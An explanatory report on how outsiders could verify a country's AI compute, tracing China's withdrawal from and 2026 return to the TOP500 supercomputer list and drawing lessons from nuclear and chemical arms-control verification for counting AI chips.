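# Verifying national AI compute when states stop disclosing supercomputer performance

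## What the TOP500 list disclosed and how its coverage of China broke down

A country's compute, the computing power it has available for artificial intelligence, depends on how many suitable chips its companies and laboratories run and how fast those chips are. Other governments care because compute limits how large an AI model a country can train and how many copies of the model it can run at once. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly for that reason, and any future agreement to limit AI development would need a way to confirm how many chips each party had. No treaty requires states to report their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

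For three decades, the nearest thing to a public record of supercomputer performance was the TOP500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. It began as an exercise for a small conference in Germany in June 1993, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and the organisers now publish a new edition every June and November. Laboratories and companies enter it voluntarily. Some people treat the list as a measure of a nation's technological prowess, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *For the first time since 2017, it’s China, not the U.S* (2026). China once had more machines on the list than any other country. It stopped entering its fastest ones around 2021, but in June 2026 it entered LineShine, which debuted in first place.

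### Units and benchmarks

Engineers measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of decimal numbers) per second, or FLOP/s. One exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s, and one petaflop/s is a thousandth of that. LineShine's listed speed is 2.198 exaflop/s.

A computing speed means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. Simulations of weather or nuclear weapons generally need 64 bits. AI training can use 16 or even 8, and the same chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists a peak for each LineShine processor of 60.3 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and 241.2 trillion at 16 bits, four times as many. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, co-founded the TOP500 and introduced the benchmark it uses to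 rank machines.

That benchmark is High Performance Linpack (HPL), which determines a machine's rank. The computer solves a system of n linear equations in n unknowns at 64-bit precision, which takes roughly (2/3)n³ operations. The score is the number of operations divided by the running time. A variant called HPL-MxP does much of the computation at lower precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy, so it is closer to the arithmetic used in AI. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, scores 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL and 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP.

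An AI chip is a processor specialised for low-precision matrix multiplication. Analysts compare other chips with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at peak. A chip's H100-equivalent (H100e) is its peak 8-bit rate divided by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e.

A high HPL rank indicates little about AI performance. In June 2026, TOP500 ranked CHIE-4, which Japan's SoftBank built from Nvidia AI chips, only 21st. The HPL score of China's LineShine is 16 times as high as CHIE-4's, but its HPL-MxP score is only 2.4 times as high. Harold writes in *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs* that China reached first place "with scale, not AI efficiency".

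### What an entry contains

To join the list, an operator runs Linpack on its machine and submits the result through the organisers' website, as Dongarra explained in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. A published entry gives the site, manufacturer, processor type, network type, core count, theoretical peak speed (Rpeak), measured Linpack speed (Rmax) and power draw. Operators can leave some of this out. For example, TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) gives no power figure for Microsoft's Eagle, which ranked seventh.

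The fields are useful to outsiders because they constrain one another. Rpeak is the number of cores times the advertised clock rate times the operations each core completes per clock cycle. In *ISC'26 recap*, an account of the June conference, supercomputing specialist Lockwood (2026) calculated from published chip data that a LineShine core completes 128 operations per cycle. Multiplying that by 13,789,440 cores and 1.55 billion cycles per second gives 2.736 exaflop/s, the Rpeak on the list.

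Readers can check the measured speed in a similar way when the operator releases details of the run. Dongarra's report gives the LineShine problem size as n = 37,647,359, and Lockwood records a running time of 16,181 seconds, about four and a half hours. Two-thirds of n³ is 3.557 × 10^22 operations, and dividing by the time gives 2.198 × 10^18 per second, which again matches the listed figure.

LineShine's measured speed is 80 percent of its peak, against 64 percent for El Capitan and 82 percent for Japan's Fugaku. The 80 percent is believable because Fugaku, like LineShine, uses general-purpose processors without separate accelerators. The listed power is also plausible. The core count implies 45,360 processors, which would draw 31 megawatts at the 690 watts each that Dongarra reports, leaving about 11 of the listed 42 megawatts for memory, network and everything else. Power is perhaps the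 most useful field to a sceptic, because a machine that draws 42 megawatts needs a substation and a cooling plant that other people can see.

These tests check for consistency, so carefully invented numbers could pass them. They also apply only to machines that somebody chose to enter. For most of the list's history, that second weakness seemed minor because the owners of the fastest machines wanted to publicize them.

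### How China's fastest machines disappeared

China's Tianhe-2A led the TOP500 from 2013 to 2015, and its Sunway TaihuLight led in 2016 and 2017 with 93 petaflop/s. But American sanctions began to narrow Chinese laboratories' access to American chips in 2015, as *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) recounts. That year the US Commerce Department put the National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2A, on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not export controlled goods without a licence. In April 2021 the department added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations, alleging that they were helping to modernise China's military. JW Insights' *ijiwei Talk EP49* covered the additions at the time. One of the seven was the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, where LineShine now stands. By mid-2022 the total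 had reached at least 12, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

At the June 2026 conference, James Lin, vice director of the high-performance computing centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, suggested that appearing on the TOP500 had led to sanctions. His slide matched Chinese entries on the ranking to names on the Entity List. Lockwood, who was in the audience, took this to mean that Washington had used the ranking to choose its targets. The overlap is only weak evidence of that, because the biggest centres would appear on both lists even if American officials had never consulted the TOP500. Their size and military customers made them targets anyway. Still, even without proof that the ranking led to sanctions, the director of a Chinese centre could conclude that publishing was too risky.

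The TOP500 list stopped including China's fastest machines in 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics, China had by then secretly begun operating the world's first exascale computer, Sunway OceanLight, and soon added Tianhe-3. The outlet reported estimates by David Kahaner of the Asian Technology Information Program that OceanLight sustained about 1.05 exaflop/s and Tianhe-3 1.3. Neither machine appeared on the list. In June 2022 the American machine Frontier became the first entry to pass one exaflop/s, while China's highest-ranked machine was still the six-year-old TaihuLight, in sixth place.

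That same month, an unnamed Chinese scientist involved with the ranking told the South China Morning Post that the supply of Chinese data had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions with the United States. The claim came from a single source and was too sweeping. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies China's technology industry, told the same newspaper that some Chinese universities were still submitting results and that it was unclear whether there had been a central order to stop.

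Most of what outsiders know about the motives comes from Dongarra, who kept visiting and asking. After a 2023 workshop in Beijing, he told Ling, in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, that Chinese scientists seemed proud of their machines, and he speculated that taking first place might provoke Washington into further restrictions. According to Asia Financial, he later gave the Wall Street Journal much the same explanation, saying that China had faster computers than the American leaders but had not submitted the results. In 2026 he added that researchers had told him they were not permitted to submit (James, 2026, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*). A specialist quoted in *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* suggested a narrower motive, that publishing might reveal that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made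 the chips, and the United States could then press TSMC to stop.

All of this is second-hand, and Dongarra labelled part of it speculation, but it is internally consistent and fits Chinese behaviour at home. The Chinese Society of Computer Science publishes its own annual ranking of the country's 100 fastest machines, and the 2024 edition contained no exascale system. The top machine was an unnamed computer at an unspecified centre, with an HPL score of 487.94 petaflop/s, Data Center Dynamics reported. Data Center Dynamics found no new entries on the list, while insideHPC, reading it through Google Translate, found two. OceanLight's absence from even a domestic list suggests that its owners, or officials above them, wanted no official figure published anywhere, and were not just snubbing a foreign ranking.

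### Two declines with different dates

Published accounts date the end of Chinese participation to between 2016 and 2023. Lockwood gives 2016, insideHPC 2017, Harold 2019 and James about 2021, while The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* gives 2023. The early dates cannot be right for all submissions. For example, processors from the Chinese firm Hygon entered the list in November 2018. The 2016 and 2017 dates instead fit the arrival of TaihuLight and its last year in first place. It was the last Chinese system to lead the list before LineShine. The 2021 date fits the absence of the exascale machines, and 2023 fits the decline in the total number of Chinese entries.

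That total stayed high long after the flagships had gone. In June 2022 China still led by number of systems, with 173 to the United States' 126. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) counts only 40 Chinese systems in the November 2025 edition. *TOP500 June 2026* (Institute of Physics Belgrade, 2026) gives 30 for the edition in which LineShine appeared. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026) gives 18 for November 2026, which placed China seventh, while the United States had 163.

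| Edition | Chinese systems | Fastest Chinese entry | Source for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 173 | Sunway TaihuLight, 93 petaflop/s | South China Morning Post |
| June 2023 | 134 | Sunway TaihuLight, 93 petaflop/s | Data Center Dynamics |
| November 2024 | 63 | Sunway TaihuLight, 93 petaflop/s | Data Center Dynamics |
| November 2025 | 40 | Sunway TaihuLight, 93 petaflop/s | Balci |
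| June 2026 | 30 | LineShine, 2,198 petaflop/s | Institute of Physics Belgrade |
| November 2026 | 18 | LineShine, 2,198 petaflop/s | Xinhua |

China's count can fall without any machine being switched off, because an entry stays on the list only until 500 faster ones push it out. The slowest machine in the November 2026 edition ran at 2.857 petaflop/s, up from 2.662 in June, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Only 27 new systems joined, the fewest ever, so only 27 left. China's total fell from 30 to 18 even though it had at least one newcomer, a China Telecom cloud system. At least 13 of the 27 departures were therefore Chinese. A decline like this reflects how long ago the owners stopped submitting machines and shows almost nothing about what they have bought since.

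### LineShine and the reasons for returning

China's LineShine debuted on the TOP500 list on 23 June 2026, joining three American machines and one German as the fifth listed exascale system. It kept first place in November, and TOP500 (2026) noted that nobody had reported any other big system from China. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 remain absent from the list.

Dongarra heard one explanation in China for why LineShine was entered when other machines were not: the project had used no government funding, so its designers felt free to submit. Lockwood quotes this from the New York Times but has doubts. Nobody at the conference named another sponsor, and the custom processors are unlikely to be used in any other system that could help pay for them. The machine also sits in a national supercomputing centre, and *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026), from Sun Yat-sen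 University, a state institution, credits the design to a team under the university's own professor Lu Yutong. Perhaps "no government funding" meant no money from the particular ministry that had forbidden submissions. Lockwood also heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission, which would make little sense if the state had no control over the project.

Experts interviewed by Reuters thought the entry had more to do with Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than with its position in AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). The parts were designed in China, and many appear to have been made there. Lockwood read the entry as a message that the American ban had failed. The researchers' own ambitions probably also played a part, since Lin told the conference that the result would bring Chinese engineering international recognition.

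These explanations are compatible, and most of them involve a change in the risks of publishing. The Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List for five years. It had already lost access to American processors and built a machine without them, so taking first place could do it little further harm. The designers withheld details that could still do damage. According to Dongarra's report, they have not stated who made the processor or by what manufacturing process. Lockwood spotted a similar gap in one of the research papers about the machine, which specifies the memory of a different Chinese exascale system in detail but, a paragraph later, describes LineShine's only as "DDR memory". A foreign supplier, if there is one, would be the obvious next target for sanctions.

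### Why silence is hard to read

An analyst who relied on the TOP500 through these years would have underestimated China's supercomputing capacity. Kahaner estimates that OceanLight and Tianhe-3 together sustained 2.35 exaflop/s, about 25 times the speed of the best Chinese machine on the list. According to Balci, all 500 systems listed in June 2024 totaled 8.21 exaflop/s, so the two missing computers equaled more than a quarter of the recorded world total. These omissions were much more misleading than random gaps would have been, because the owners of the fastest machines had the strongest reason to withhold results. Old entries that stayed on the list also made its coverage look better than it was.

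An argument from economics seems to offer a way to interpret a country's silence. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows the quality of a product and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average, 0.5, so any seller with a better product gains by proving it. Those who are still silent now average 0.25, so the sellers above 0.25 disclose too, and the process continues until only the very worst have no reason to disclose. Buyers should therefore treat silence as a sign of low quality. By the same reasoning, a country that stops submitting results would have nothing worth submitting.

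The argument assumes that disclosure carries no penalty. Suppose, on the same scale, that an owner's prestige equals the quality outsiders believe the machine to have, and that publishing any result above 0.8 brings sanctions that outweigh the prestige. Owners above 0.8 now stay silent. That raises the average quality of the silent group, which gives owners of weak machines a reason to stay silent too, since outsiders may mistake their machines for strong ones. The process stops when the weakest published machine is exactly as good as the average hidden one. With these numbers that happens at about 0.43, and a penalty above 0.57 is enough to keep even the best machine hidden. Outsiders therefore see only the machines between 0.43 and 0.8, while the weakest and strongest stay hidden.

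China's record resembles this among its fastest machines. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that every Chinese machine in the November 2024 edition ran at less than 100 petaflop/s. Research papers, meanwhile, kept describing work on computers more than ten times as fast. Those papers convinced Dongarra that China had exascale machines, which he could not have concluded from missing entries alone. The model also fits the return in 2026, when the penalty for this one centre had shrunk. It gives no reason to expect the other hidden machines to be listed, because their owners may still depend on foreign suppliers.

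### The American machines that are missing

The United States also has large gaps in its TOP500 entries. The Express Tribune reported that most cloud companies do not take part and that the biggest American AI clusters are mostly absent. The newspaper cites research by Pilz and colleagues which found that Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's xAI, probably outperformed El Capitan. It also quotes an expert, Goodrich, who judged that LineShine would not make the top five if such clusters were counted.

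Fear of sanctions cannot explain why American cloud companies leave machines off the list. A likelier reason is that a full Linpack run takes a good deal of tuning, occupies an entire cluster for hours, and wins a cloud company no customers. As with China's missing machines, the list then understates how much compute exists. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that five American cloud companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Yet Microsoft's Eagle is the only cloud company machine in the top ten.

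The TOP500 recorded how fast certain machines solved linear equations at 64-bit precision, and most of those at the top belonged to public laboratories. It therefore never measured national AI compute, even when China was participating fully. This hardly mattered while AI was a small part of computing. Today, anyone estimating total American AI compute has to use chip sales, company accounts and satellite images of data centres, much as they would for China.

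## Deciding what can be checked: lessons from arms control

Testing any figure for a country's total compute requires breaking it into smaller claims, each of which an observation could disprove. Governments that wanted to limit one another's weapons have had to do the same since the 1950s, and their records show which kinds of claim they managed to check.

### From one machine to a whole country

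The easiest claim to check is that a single machine, LineShine, runs Linpack at 2.198 exaflop/s. Its location is known, its owners want people to believe them, and a visitor could watch the operators repeat the run in an afternoon.

It is harder to check that a named site holds N AI chips. Somebody has to enter the building and count them, or infer the number from outside, and the count holds only for that day. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, describes several ways to falsify a count in its safeguards glossary. A state can borrow material from another facility during an inspection or replace real items with dummies, and a data centre operator could do both with servers.

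A claim that the national stock is below X chips covers every site, including sites the verifier doesn't know about. Accurate counts at known sites therefore can't confirm the claim, although finding one such unknown site could refute it. The verifier also needs a separate estimate of supply, calculated as chips made and imported minus chips exported and scrapped. The claim needs a counting rule too, because the two sides may disagree about whether a five-year-old graphics card is an AI chip.

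Harder still is the claim that no undeclared site holds more than Y chips. Supply figures can support a national ceiling without revealing where a single chip is. To rule out a hidden site, the verifier must search the whole territory or tie nearly every chip to a known building, and the total error has to be smaller than the site. Suppose analysts put a country's stock at 1 million chips, give or take 10 percent, and inspectors count 950,000 at declared sites. Those figures support a ceiling of 1.2 million comfortably. But up to 150,000 chips could be somewhere else, so they cannot exclude a hidden site of 20,000. (A very large Y makes things easier again, since a secret site with a million chips would need more than a gigawatt of power.)

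### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors call a state's declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Timing a machine or counting the chips at a declared site tests correctness. Verifying that a country is under a national compute ceiling, or that it has no hidden sites, requires testing completeness.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors in Iraq had been checking the material that Iraq declared. After the war, they discovered a large nuclear weapons programme that it had not declared. In response, the agency began an effort in 1993 to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

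Even with those powers, the agency does not try to prove that a state has no hidden nuclear activity, and it acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. The best finding a state can receive is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency draws this conclusion when it has reviewed all its information and found no indications of diversion or undeclared activity. The conclusion's reliability therefore depends on how thoroughly the inspectors were able to look.

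*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the AI problem in much the same way. A verifier would first check that the declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, and then that there are no undeclared uses. The second task is a question of completeness, and includes confirming that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

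### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" shows what can happen when analysts have to judge completeness with little evidence. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, American agencies had to estimate how many it was deploying. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, ending the overflights. Analysts therefore relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet industry could build. In February 1960, a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

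In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. The estimate of June 1961 still put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 50 to 100. By September, satellites had covered many more of the areas where analysts expected launch sites, and a new estimate lowered the number to between 10 and 25. Historians now put the true number at about four.

Analysts had also failed to find large numbers of launch sites before 1961, but that failure was weaker evidence that the sites did not exist. Suppose an analyst estimates that a hidden site exists with probability p, and that a search would find it with probability d if it did. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the site exists falls to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If p is 20 percent, a failed search lowers it to about 15 percent when d is 30 percent, and to about 2 percent when d is 90 percent.

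The early forecasts went wrong mainly because they assumed the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. Soviet factories might have built hundreds, but the first model was so cumbersome that the leadership deployed only a handful and waited for its successor. Interests also played a part, as the US Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers of its own and was still holding out for a higher figure in September 1961. Secrecy made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, while gaps in the TOP500 made China look weaker, so an analyst cannot correct for missing data by always adjusting in the same direction.

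### New START

Satellites suited missile monitoring because launch sites are large and do not move. Arms control negotiators later adopted the term "national technical means" for the satellites and other remote intelligence that a state operates without the other side's help. From the 1970s, American and Soviet treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. To count them, the two countries needed each other's cooperation, most recently under New START, which entered into force in February 2011.

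New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Its counting rules made those limits practical. The parties counted the warheads mounted on each missile, but they counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, even though it could carry many more. Bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so an accurate count would have meant searching storage bunkers. The negotiators accepted a less accurate number that both sides could check.

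The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how the treaty's checks worked. Twice a year, each side declared its total deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. Between updates, it notified the other side when a missile moved in or out of deployment. The Quincy Institute counts hundreds of notifications and 18 on-site inspections a year. In warhead inspections, the host declared how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check.

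They could do this for up to ten missiles a year. If a tenth of the declarations were false, ten random picks would have a 65 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9^10). If only one in a hundred were false, the chance would fall to 10 percent. The inspections were therefore good at exposing widespread cheating but would probably miss cheating on a small scale, though the State Department also valued them as a deterrent.

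New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended the treaty and ended its declarations and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own. Russia had declared 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Its last declaration, in September 2022, was 1,549, one below the limit.

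For 2024, the State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the limits. But it could not certify that Russia had stayed under 1,550 warheads, and judged that Russia may have gone over by a small number for part of the year. American intelligence could still support a claim with a wide margin after cooperation ended, but not a narrow one. The department conceded that some uncertainty about the exact number would have remained even with inspections. A limit on chips that is easy to check when a country is far below it would likewise become hard to check once the gap is smaller than the error in the estimate.

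New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its central limits for another year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* notes that the Senate's requirement for annual compliance reports expired too. The public may now learn less about what American intelligence can still see.

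### How nuclear inspectors set a quantity and a deadline

A verifier has to decide how large a violation must be to matter and how quickly to detect it. To set the size, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This quantity includes material that would be lost in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass. To set the deadline for detection, the agency starts from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

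| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium in a pure compound | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

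The conversion times in the IAEA glossary assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. As the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains, inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time, although they may take longer in a state where the agency has found no sign of undeclared activity. This deadline determines how often they must visit, which is normally once a month for highly enriched uranium.

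Critics have long argued that 8 kg of plutonium is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kg. The figures are partly conventions, but they rest on nuclear physics, which does not change from year to year, so inspectors can plan around them.

### Iran and the loss of continuity

Nuclear inspectors seal containers and install cameras so that they can show that the material they counted last time is still there, without recounting everything on every visit. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and has lost it in Iran.

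In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors out of the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency's cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held on to the footage, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras. Crisis Group reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had already warned in 2021 that confidence in continuity was falling. It also quotes him later telling the agency's board that any new baseline, a full account of the programme from which monitoring could restart, would take considerable time and carry an uncertainty that grew the longer the situation lasted.

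By mid-2025 the agency said it would never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made, according to The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025). But it had a good count of the uranium because inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants.

That ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent on that day, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 percent, the total contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The unverified 8 kg contains about 5 kg of uranium-235, or a fifth of a significant quantity. A year later the agency could not give the size, composition or location of the stockpile.

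The uranium estimate is probably less out of date than the centrifuge count. The war destroyed or badly damaged the plants known to have produced the uranium, so unless Iran is running another plant, the total should have changed little, even if somebody has moved the material. An unmonitored workshop, however, can make more centrifuges every month. Likewise, an old count of a country's chips would be more useful if the verifier could still see new ones arriving.

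Iran may have another enrichment plant, which it declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it is in a tunnel complex that had also stored highly enriched uranium. In commercial satellite images, the agency saw vehicles regularly coming and going at the tunnel entrance. It could not tell what they were carrying, so it asked Iran for access.

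Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in June and September 2026, but Iran has not let them into any of the sites bombed in 2025. In November, Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also demanded that nobody misuse information about its programme. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran has taken a more extreme position than the Chinese supercomputing specialists who suspect that TOP500 entries led to sanctions, but it has a similar worry that people who read a disclosure may use it against whoever made it.

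### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chips are mostly in commercial hands, and in that respect they are closer to chemicals than to missiles or enriched uranium. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, to make ink and dyes, but a weapons programme can turn it into mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this by sorting chemicals into three schedules by danger and commercial use. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, a state must declare each plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year. For the more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2, the threshold is usually one tonne, though for one of them it is one kilogram. Whether a plant must be declared depends on what it handles and how much, so nobody has to judge the owner's intentions.

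The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well for declared weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the last declared stockpile was gone by July 2023. Checking that declarations are complete has been harder. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

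On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of receiving the request. The host can protect secrets by covering equipment or restricting which rooms inspectors enter, and it can wait up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them into the site.

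No member has ever requested an inspection of a suspicious site. An accuser would have to name the site, which might reveal how its intelligence agencies found it. The accused state might remove the evidence in time, and inspectors who found nothing would appear to clear it. It could also demand an inspection in return. These explanations are partly guesswork, since governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection, but they suggest that a right to inspect suspicious sites does little good if using it amounts to a public accusation. An agreement on AI chips might do better with routine visits to randomly chosen sites, since these would not imply that anyone had cheated.

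### What carries over to chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a scheme that closely follows the nuclear model. States would declare their AI chips, and inspectors would visit data centres to count them and install cameras. After that, the inspectors would mainly check that the chips had not been moved, while others monitored the factories for new ones. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. The scheme needs a baseline, a counting rule and continuity of knowledge. The rule could be to count in H100-equivalents. Like the counting rule for bombers, this would give up some accuracy to get a number that both sides can calculate.

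The comparison with uranium is weakest on physical traces. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium long after the rest has been moved, but servers leave no such residue. Chips are detectable mainly while they are running, through the power they draw and the heat they release. Size matters less, since a few lorries could carry either the servers for 4,000 H100s or Iran's highly enriched uranium. Uranium is easier to control because enriching it takes a specialised plant, while anyone with enough electricity and cooling can use a chip as delivered.

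The number of chips and their private ownership are harder problems. Under New START, each side tracked several hundred missiles and bombers, all held by the military, whereas one large data centre may hold more than 100,000 chips. Companies own most of these chips, rent them to customers, and have trade secrets on them. Baker and colleagues therefore treat confidentiality as a basic requirement and warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information.

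Plutonium made decades ago still works in a bomb, so a gap in a nuclear baseline can matter indefinitely. A gap in a chip baseline matters less over time, because chips fall behind within a few years. If a country's compute doubles every year, a gap equal to 10 percent of the original stock shrinks to about 1 percent of the total after three years, provided that inspectors track all the new chips. If they don't, even a perfect baseline soon becomes worthless.

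### Why compute has no significant quantity

No government or agency has set an agreed equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium for chips. The arithmetic is easy enough. Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, which was the reporting threshold in an American executive order of 2023, since revoked. The number of chips needed is

N = C / (r × u × T)

where C is the total number of operations, r is a chip's peak speed, u is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 running at 40 percent of its 8-bit peak performs about 8 × 10^14 operations per second. A developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 16,000 of them, but one willing to wait a year would need only 4,000.

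The quantity and the deadline therefore depend on each other, unlike for plutonium. With 64,000 hidden chips, the run would take about three weeks, so a verifier who checked every three months could miss it. Splitting the chips across sites makes detection harder still. Scher and Thiergart suggest that sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites.

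The threshold of 10^26 would not stay meaningful for long either. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a given model, the significant quantity halves too, and a site that was too small to matter last year may matter now. Governments also worry about more than training. Running a copy of an existing model can take far fewer chips and can start as soon as somebody loads it, so there is no conversion time to base a deadline on.

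Nuclear inspectors could set their figures because governments had agreed that the outcome to prevent was a bomb. Governments have not agreed on such an outcome for AI, and Baker and colleagues treat the choice of effective technical rules as a separate, unsolved problem. For now, analysts have to pick X and Y themselves and should say which use of the chips they have in mind. Evidence that rules out a secret site of 16,000 chips may be enough for someone worried about a three-month training run, but it does not rule out a site of 4,000 chips that runs for a year.

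## Estimating a machine or a national total from partial figures

A limit of 16,000 chips, or any other number, is useful only if an analyst can estimate how many chips a country has. Owners who withhold this count often release partial information. For example, scientists describe a processor in a research paper, or a ministry announces a total in exaflop/s without stating the precision. From such details, an analyst can estimate a machine's speed from its parts or convert a national total into a number of chips.

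### Peak speed from parts

The formula behind the TOP500's Rpeak also works for machines that aren't on the list. It gives the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every tick of the clock:

peak speed = processors × cores per processor × clock rate × operations per core per cycle

The last factor depends on the processor's design. Each core in LineShine's processor, the LX2, has a matrix unit that takes two rows of eight 64-bit numbers, multiplies every number in one row by every number in the other, and adds the 64 products to running totals. Lockwood counts each multiplication and each addition as one operation, which makes 128 per cycle. With 304 cores at 1.55 GHz, one LX2 peaks at 60.3 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second). A node has two LX2s and peaks at 120.6 teraflop/s.

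LineShine's TOP500 entry lists 13,789,440 cores, which is exactly 22,680 nodes. Dongarra gives the same number of nodes, as does *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulating the brain. But James reported 20,480 nodes beside the same core count. Both figures can't be right, because 20,480 nodes would have only 12,451,840 cores. (An earlier article in Tom's Hardware did this multiplication and lost the leading 1, which left LineShine with 2,451,840 cores.)

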